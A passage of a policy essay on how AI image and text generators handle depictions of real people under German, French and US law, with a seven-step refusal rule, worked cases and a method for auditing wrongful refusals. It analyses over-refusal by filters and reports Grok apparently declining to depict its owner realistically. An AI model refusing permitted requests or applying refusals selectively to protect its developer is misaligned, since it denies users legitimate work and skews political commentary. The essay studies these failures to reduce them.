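Satire that looks nothing like a photograph is a harder case. In 1987, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to protect cartoons that showed the Bavarian premier Franz Josef Strauß as a copulating pig, because they attacked his dignity. In 2007, the European Court of Human Rights found by four votes to three that Austria had violated freedom of expression by banning a painting of naked public figures in sexual situations, even though the painting used newspaper photographs for their faces. American law would almost certainly protect both works.

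A model should therefore be willing to draw a president as the naked emperor from Andersen's tale, if the image is obviously a cartoon and shows nothing explicit. It should decline to draw cartoons of real people having sex. That would rule out the Austrian painting, and the Strasbourg majority's reasoning suggests this is a real loss. However, allowing such cartoons would mostly help people who want to humiliate a classmate or a former girlfriend, and painters can still make such works without a model.

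Written portrayals need slightly different rules because the new offences do not cover prose, and people have legitimate reasons to write about sex. A model should not invent explicit scenes about a real person, or about a renamed character readers would recognise as that person. It can discuss a documented affair in a biography. It can also help someone describe an assault she suffered, for the police or in a memoir, because refusing would protect the attacker rather than her.

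### Minors

None of these exceptions applies to anyone under 18. When the person depicted is a minor, the TAKE IT DOWN Act drops the public-concern element and raises the maximum sentence to three years. All three countries also have separate and much harsher laws against sexual images of children. A model should refuse every sexual depiction of a minor, including drawings and stories. Neither the child nor a parent can consent, and claiming that the depiction is art, satire, news or education does not make it acceptable. If the person's age is unclear, the model should assume they are a minor. It should also refuse to sexualise an adult celebrity as a child.

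A pupil who finds a fake nude of herself online may well ask a chatbot what to do. The model should explain how to report the picture and have it removed, but a filter based only on topic would block her question.

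## Combining the doctrines into one rule for models

A developer can refuse sexual depictions of real people in every country, because few users have a good reason to want them. The rest of its policy is harder to decide, since German, French and American courts would often disagree about the same picture. The developer could follow the law where the user is, apply the strictest law to everyone, require consent for every realistic depiction, or allow any depiction that is unlikely to do some specific harm. Each option has a decent case for it, and each disadvantages different people.

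### Following the user's local law

The main argument for following local law is legitimacy. Germans can elect politicians who will change the KUG, and Californians can do the same for their statute, but nobody votes on a developer's terms of service. If a legislature lets people mock politicians with realistic pictures, a software company has little right to overrule it.

X partly adopted this design in January 2026. It banned users worldwide from undressing people in existing photographs with Grok, but it blocked them from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW reported. A woman's protection against a generated bikini picture therefore depended on the user's location rather than her own country's law.

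Most of the harm from this design falls on the people depicted. A user in a permissive country can make a picture of someone in a strict one and post it where that person's neighbours will see it. Photographers once exploited a similar gap with pictures of Caroline of Monaco. A user can also use a VPN to make his connection appear to come from another country.

Courts don't treat the user's location as decisive either. The French actor Olivier Martinez sued a British newspaper in Paris over an item on its website about him and the singer Kylie Minogue. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that someone in his position can sue for the whole damage in the member state where his interests are centred, usually the one where he lives. The EU's general regulation on which country's law then applies excludes personality rights, so each country uses its own rule. German law lets the injured person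 choose between the law of the place where the wrongdoer acted and the law of the place where the harm occurred.

A 2010 federal statute gives American developers some protection at home by barring US courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. It is less clear whether the statute covers judgments based purely on the image right, and it does not protect a developer's money or staff in Europe.

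"Local law" is also hard to define within the United States. About 38 states recognise a right of publicity and about 23 extend it to the dead, according to *Zooming in on AI*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. Karabegovic finds it difficult to draw general conclusions from American law because so much of it depends on individual cases.

### Applying the strictest law everywhere

A developer that applies the strictest law to everyone doesn't need to know where anyone is. A nurse in Brazil gets the same protection as a nurse in Bavaria, and the developer will rarely lose a lawsuit. This makes the approach very attractive to a small company without lawyers in a dozen countries.

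However, no country is the strictest on everything. French judges are strict about holiday pictures, while Indiana protects people's likenesses for 100 years after they die. According to A&O Shearman, Chinese rules require separate consent from anyone whose face or voice is edited to make a deepfake. A developer that combined the strictest parts of each law would have a rule stricter than any country has chosen, without the exceptions that make each law tolerable at home. Taken literally, this approach would also stop users in Denmark from making images that insult the Thai king, because Thailand punishes such insults with up to 15 years in prison. No developer would go that far, but one that chooses which strict laws to count is making policy and can no longer say that it is just following the law.

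The burden falls on users who want to comment on powerful people. Unlike an advertising agency, a teacher or local cartoonist usually can't afford to hire a photographer or buy a licence.

### Requiring consent for every realistic depiction

Performers' unions come closest to supporting a general consent rule. After OpenAI launched Sora 2, SAG-AFTRA's leaders wrote that nobody should use a person's image, likeness or voice without "affirmative, informed consent", and that an opt-out does not count as consent, according to TheWrap.

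Their British counterpart, Equity, wants legislation. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) describes its plan, which would give professional performers a property right they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone else could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. More than 6,000 people had signed Equity's open letter by 30 November 2026, according to TheWrap's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026). The British government says it will begin consulting on digital replicas before the end of the year.

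The unions have a good argument for requiring consent before a model makes a realistic replica of someone. An opt-out puts the work on people who may never have heard of the model, and realism lets a replica replace an actor or fool her relatives. Users could still make cartoons, caricatures and prose about real people, so this rule would restrict much less expression than a ban on names. The model would also only have to establish whether the person agreed, rather than predict harm.

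Neither union seems to want a rule that broad in law. The letter on Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers* calls for rights against "malicious" replicas, and SAG-AFTRA supports the NO FAKES Act, which has exclusions for news and satire. A model that required consent for every realistic depiction would go further than that bill. It would refuse to reconstruct a cabinet meeting for a documentary unless the ministers approved, or to create a realistic scene for a political satire without the politician's permission. Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) raises a similar concern about the 2025 bill, which it describes as especially risky for authors who use public figures in fiction or commentary, even if they don't intend to deceive or profit.

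Consent also protects people less when they can't realistically refuse. In a June 2026 letter quoted by EFF, civil liberties groups warned that a background actor who signs a release on set could lose control of their face for years. Famous actors can negotiate such terms, but extras mostly can't. Even the actors' union Equity failed to get safeguards on deleting replicas into its latest agreement with British producers, Inquisitr reports.

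### Allowing depictions unless a specific harm is likely

Free-speech groups have written mostly about legislation rather than what a private company should refuse, but a developer can borrow their reasoning. In its one-page briefing *NO FAKES Act* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) concedes that deceptive replicas can do real harm, for example by making people think someone endorsed a product or behaved badly. It wants Congress to fill any gaps in existing law with targeted, proportionate fixes. In a letter (CDT, 2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology and eight other groups object that the NO FAKES Act covers "highly realistic" imagery whether or not it deceives anyone or harms the person depicted.

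The critics' best evidence is how people have used other broad powers to remove speech. *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (Inserra 2026), a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, cites studies of copyright takedown notices in which the share that were false or improper ranged from 5% to 70%. That range is too wide to predict much about likeness complaints, though even 5% would matter on a large platform. Inserra also reports that Senator Peter Welch argued for the NO FAKES Act in committee because it would stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, which in his view "was not satire". American courts protect few kinds of speech more strongly than attacks on serving politicians, so the critics are right to worry that the Act could be used to remove them.

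Under this design, the people depicted bear the consequences of the model's mistakes. The model has to predict harm from a sentence or two, and when its prediction is wrong, the person in the picture is often the last to find out. Existing laws, which Inserra argues already address the harms, only help someone who can find the culprit and afford to sue. A harm test can also miss injuries that don't damage anyone's finances or reputation. If a man turns his neighbour into a recurring comic character in realistic videos, an American lawyer might struggle to identify any damage, but German and French judges would still protect her.

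### Using different designs for different requests

A developer can use different rules for different kinds of depiction. A harm test works best for politicians, cartoons and most prose, where consent rules do the most damage. Consent works better for advertising and for realistic depictions of private people, who gain nothing from being open to public comment. Refusing everywhere makes sense for sexual depictions.

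Local law is most useful as a supplement to the general rule. A developer has to obey laws that apply to the company itself, such as California's rule for anyone who "produces" a replica of a dead performer, but it can limit the resulting blocks to the places that require them. Since most likeness law applies only once a depiction is published, there should be fairly few of these blocks.

The table puts these choices in an order. The model works through the steps and usually tries to change a request before refusing it.

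| Step | What the model decides | Where the step comes from | What no law dictates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifiability | Whether a fair share of the likely audience would recognise a real person. If not, the other steps don't apply, except the ban on sexualising minors. | German audience test; "readily identifiable" in American statutes | Presuming that every uploaded face or voice is recognisable |
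| 2. Fixed refusals | Refuse sexual depictions, and fakes plainly meant for blackmail or fraud. | French and American offences; the German intimate sphere | Refusing before anyone publishes, even if the user claims consent |
| 3. Evidence of consent | If the person agreed to this use, go straight to step 6. | German and French rules limiting consent to its purpose | How much proof each level of risk requires |
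| 4. Endorsement | Without consent, don't make anyone appear to recommend a product. | All three countries | Judging by the picture, since the model can't see the campaign |
| 5. Role and subject | If the scene concerns a public role or real news, don't require consent. Otherwise allow only mild scenes without good evidence of consent. | German graduated protection concept; French link to public functions | Applying this to American users, whose law seldom requires it |
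| 6. Realism and deception | If strangers could believe an invented scene, make it visibly unreal. Decline if the user insists on a convincing fake that could do damage. | German ruling on hidden alterations; French montage offence; American defamation law | Not trusting a label alone; deciding how much damage is too much |
| 7. Remaining interests | Remove what would still hurt someone badly, such as a medical secret or an old conviction. | KUG section 23(2); French dignity rule; German scale for novels | Using the German ten-year period for relatives' objections worldwide |

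Fixed refusals come before consent in the rule so that users gain nothing by lying about consent. Endorsement comes before public role because otherwise a minister's public role would justify putting her in an advertisement. A joke like Sixt's about Lafontaine can still pass because it isn't an endorsement.

Consent leads to step 6 instead of ending the matter because the person depicted can't consent on behalf of the audience. For example, a candidate might approve a realistic generated video of himself rescuing a child from a flood. His image right wouldn't stop the video, since only he could invoke it, but voters would still be deceived.

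When the model changes a request, it should tell the user what it changed and why.

Much of the right-hand column reflects the developer's discretion, so the developer shouldn't present the whole order as a legal requirement. The model would decline to make many depictions that American users could lawfully publish, and the developer should defend those refusals as its own decisions.

### Eight requests

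The table covers cases where nobody depicted has consented and the user will publish the result. Courts have decided very few cases about generated pictures, so the legal answers are predictions.

| Request | Germany | France | United States | The model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic photograph of two leaders signing a treaty at a summit that never took place | Probably unlawful, since it records no event and hides that fact | An offence unless the publisher discloses the fake; a civil claim is possible too | Usually lawful, since it sells nothing and may damage nobody's reputation | Offers a drawing, or the scene with invented leaders |
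| A cartoon of one of these leaders asleep at the summit | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Draws it |
| A realistic video of a neighbour staggering home drunk, made from an uploaded photograph | Unlawful | Unlawful | Hard to stop if it is obviously a joke; possibly defamatory if viewers believe it | Declines, and offers an invented character |
| A film actor recommending a telephone | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful in most states | Declines without a licence, and offers an invented customer |
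| A named burglary suspect, otherwise unknown, in handcuffs, for a local news site | Probably unlawful to show his face | An offence before conviction | Usually lawful if accurate; risky if the picture adds damaging inventions | Draws the arrest with an unrecognisable figure |
| A realistic comedy clip of a civil-rights leader, murdered in 1968, competing in a baking show | Lawful unless it seriously distorts his life | Lawful unless it injures his relatives | Probably lawful as comedy, though state laws differ | Makes it, with visible signs that the scene is invented |
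| A realistic nude picture of a singer | Unlawful; the pending bill would also punish making it | A crime to share | A federal crime to publish if the user intends harm or causes it | Refuses |
| A story about a former partner, for the user's blog | Depends on how recognisable she is and how intimate the details are | Similar, but without a formula | Usually lawful unless readers would take damaging inventions as fact | Writes it with another name, job and town |

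The model departs furthest from American law on the summit photograph. The picture would harm viewers, who might think a war was over and who have no claim under likeness law in any of the three countries. Some users will have good reasons to want it. A director planning a political thriller, for instance, loses something if the leaders have to be fictional, although many thrillers use invented presidents.

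The suspect's case depends on French press law, which since 2000 has made it an offence to publish an image of an identifiable person in handcuffs without their consent if no court has convicted them. The maximum fine is €15,000. The law covers images in any medium, so it could well apply to generated ones. The news site loses very little by using an anonymous figure in the drawing, because its text can report the arrest as fully as local law allows.

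If the user instead wanted a realistic clip of the civil-rights leader stealing the cakes, the request would fail at step 7, as would the shoplifting videos of King on Sora. The leader's relatives could not block the original baking clip, since he died far more than ten years ago.

The four original designs lead to different outcomes for the neighbour. A model following local law would make the video for many American users, while one that applied the strictest law or required consent would refuse. Under a harm test, the outcome depends on the model's prediction of whether people will believe she was drunk, and the model has no information about her or them.

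### How many refusals would be wrong

Even a good rule will produce wrongful refusals, because the filter or model that applies it makes mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests to depict real people, suppose the rule requires the model to refuse 500, or 5%. If the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the other 9,500, it makes 450 correct refusals and 475 wrongful ones, and lets through 50 requests it should have refused. Just over half of its refusals are then wrongful, although it handles almost 95% of all requests correctly.

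The share of refusals that are correct is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

where p is the share of requests that the model should refuse, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and w is the share of acceptable requests that it wrongly refuses. With c at 90% and w at 5%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Requests that the model should refuse | Correct refusals | Wrongful refusals | Bad requests missed | Share of refusals that are correct |
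|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 50 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 100 | 67% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 200 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 500 | 95% |

Correct and wrongful refusals are equal in number when p is about 5.3%. Below that, catching more bad requests hardly improves the balance. If the filter in the 5% example caught 99% of bad requests, it would correctly refuse 495 requests but still wrongly refuse 475. Cutting the wrongful refusal rate from 5% to 1% would lower that 475 to 95.

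But the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. Suppose the developer loosened the filter so that it caught 80% of the bad requests and wrongly refused only 2% of the rest. In the 5% example, this would prevent 285 wrongful refusals and let through another 50 bad requests. The change is worth making if a missed request does less than 5.7 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may be true of unflattering but harmless pictures of ministers, but it is certainly not true of fake nudes, because one miss can hurt someone for years.

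A single threshold for all requests about real people is therefore a mistake. Requests to change the clothes in an uploaded photograph probably include a much larger share of bad requests than those for political cartoons, so the developer can justifiably filter them more strictly. The developer should also keep measuring that share, since it can change within days, as it seems to have done with Grok in late 2025. Offering an altered picture, such as a drawing instead of a photograph, also helps because the user loses less than with a refusal.

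### Auditing the rule

To find its wrongful refusals, a developer needs test requests that the model ought to fulfil. The Sony AI benchmark had none.

**Paired requests** are probably the best method. An auditor writes two requests that differ in one respect and decides in advance whether the answers should differ:

- A cartoon of a minister asleep in parliament should get the same answer whichever party she belongs to.
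- A realistic picture of her asleep in parliament should get a more cautious answer than the cartoon.
- A birthday story about somebody's uncle Thomas Müller should not trigger rules meant for the footballer.
- A user who adds the word "parody" to an otherwise identical request should gain almost nothing by it.

The auditor should repeat each request several times, because the same model can accept a prompt once and refuse it a minute later.

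Political balance needs particular care. In *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, Graves (2025) fears that political pressure could leave half of the image generators willing to mock only Democrats, while the other half refuse to show real people at all. Graves also says that Grok won't show its owner, Elon Musk, at his current age or weight. Auditors should therefore also test how a model depicts its developer's executives and investors.

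Overall refusal rates can mislead because users may send worse requests about one party's politicians, a problem that matched pairs avoid. Suppose an auditor runs 200 pairs and the model treats the two politicians differently in 30 of them. An unbiased model should favor each party in about half of those 30. A split of 22 to 8 or worse would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the developer would have to look for a cause. The politicians in each pair must differ in party but match on office and conduct, so a president should not be paired with an opposition councillor.

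It is harder to test how a model treats private people than how it treats celebrities, because auditors can't just type in names from a list and shouldn't use photographs of strangers. A developer could pay volunteers of different ages and backgrounds to supply photographs and voice recordings, with written consent to specific tests. Reuters did this on a small scale when it tested Grok. Generated faces are cheaper, but a model may treat them differently from real ones. For sexual requests, the auditor should record whether the system would have complied and destroy any output at once. Nobody should run such tests with pictures of children.

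The refusal message should name the step that caused the refusal, so that a user who appeals can correct a misunderstanding, for example by explaining that he is the man in the picture. People should then review a sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed, because most users won't appeal. The reviewers should include lawyers or journalists familiar with each country's law. If they overturn many refusals at one step, the developer knows where to loosen the rule.

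Complaints come from people who find themselves in a picture, and many won't have an account with the developer. They need a form that doesn't require one and a way to establish whether the developer's model made the picture. OpenAI said it had internal image and audio search tools that could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy. Such tools require the company to keep some record of what it generated. Those records create their own privacy risk, so the company should delete them after a fixed period.

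A complaint should start a review under the same seven steps. If it led automatically to a block, politicians would regain the veto that step 5 denies them. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of harm, since some will be unjustified and many injured people will never discover the picture. Auditors can partly correct for this by also checking a random sample of fulfilled requests.

Developers need to repeat all this with each new model, because a threshold that was reasonable for the old model may be too loose for the new one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a model that edits pictures more consistently than its predecessor and keeps more of the original details, with safeguards built on the same foundations. Better editing helps someone who wants a new background for a family portrait, but it also makes a fake based on a neighbour's photograph more convincing.
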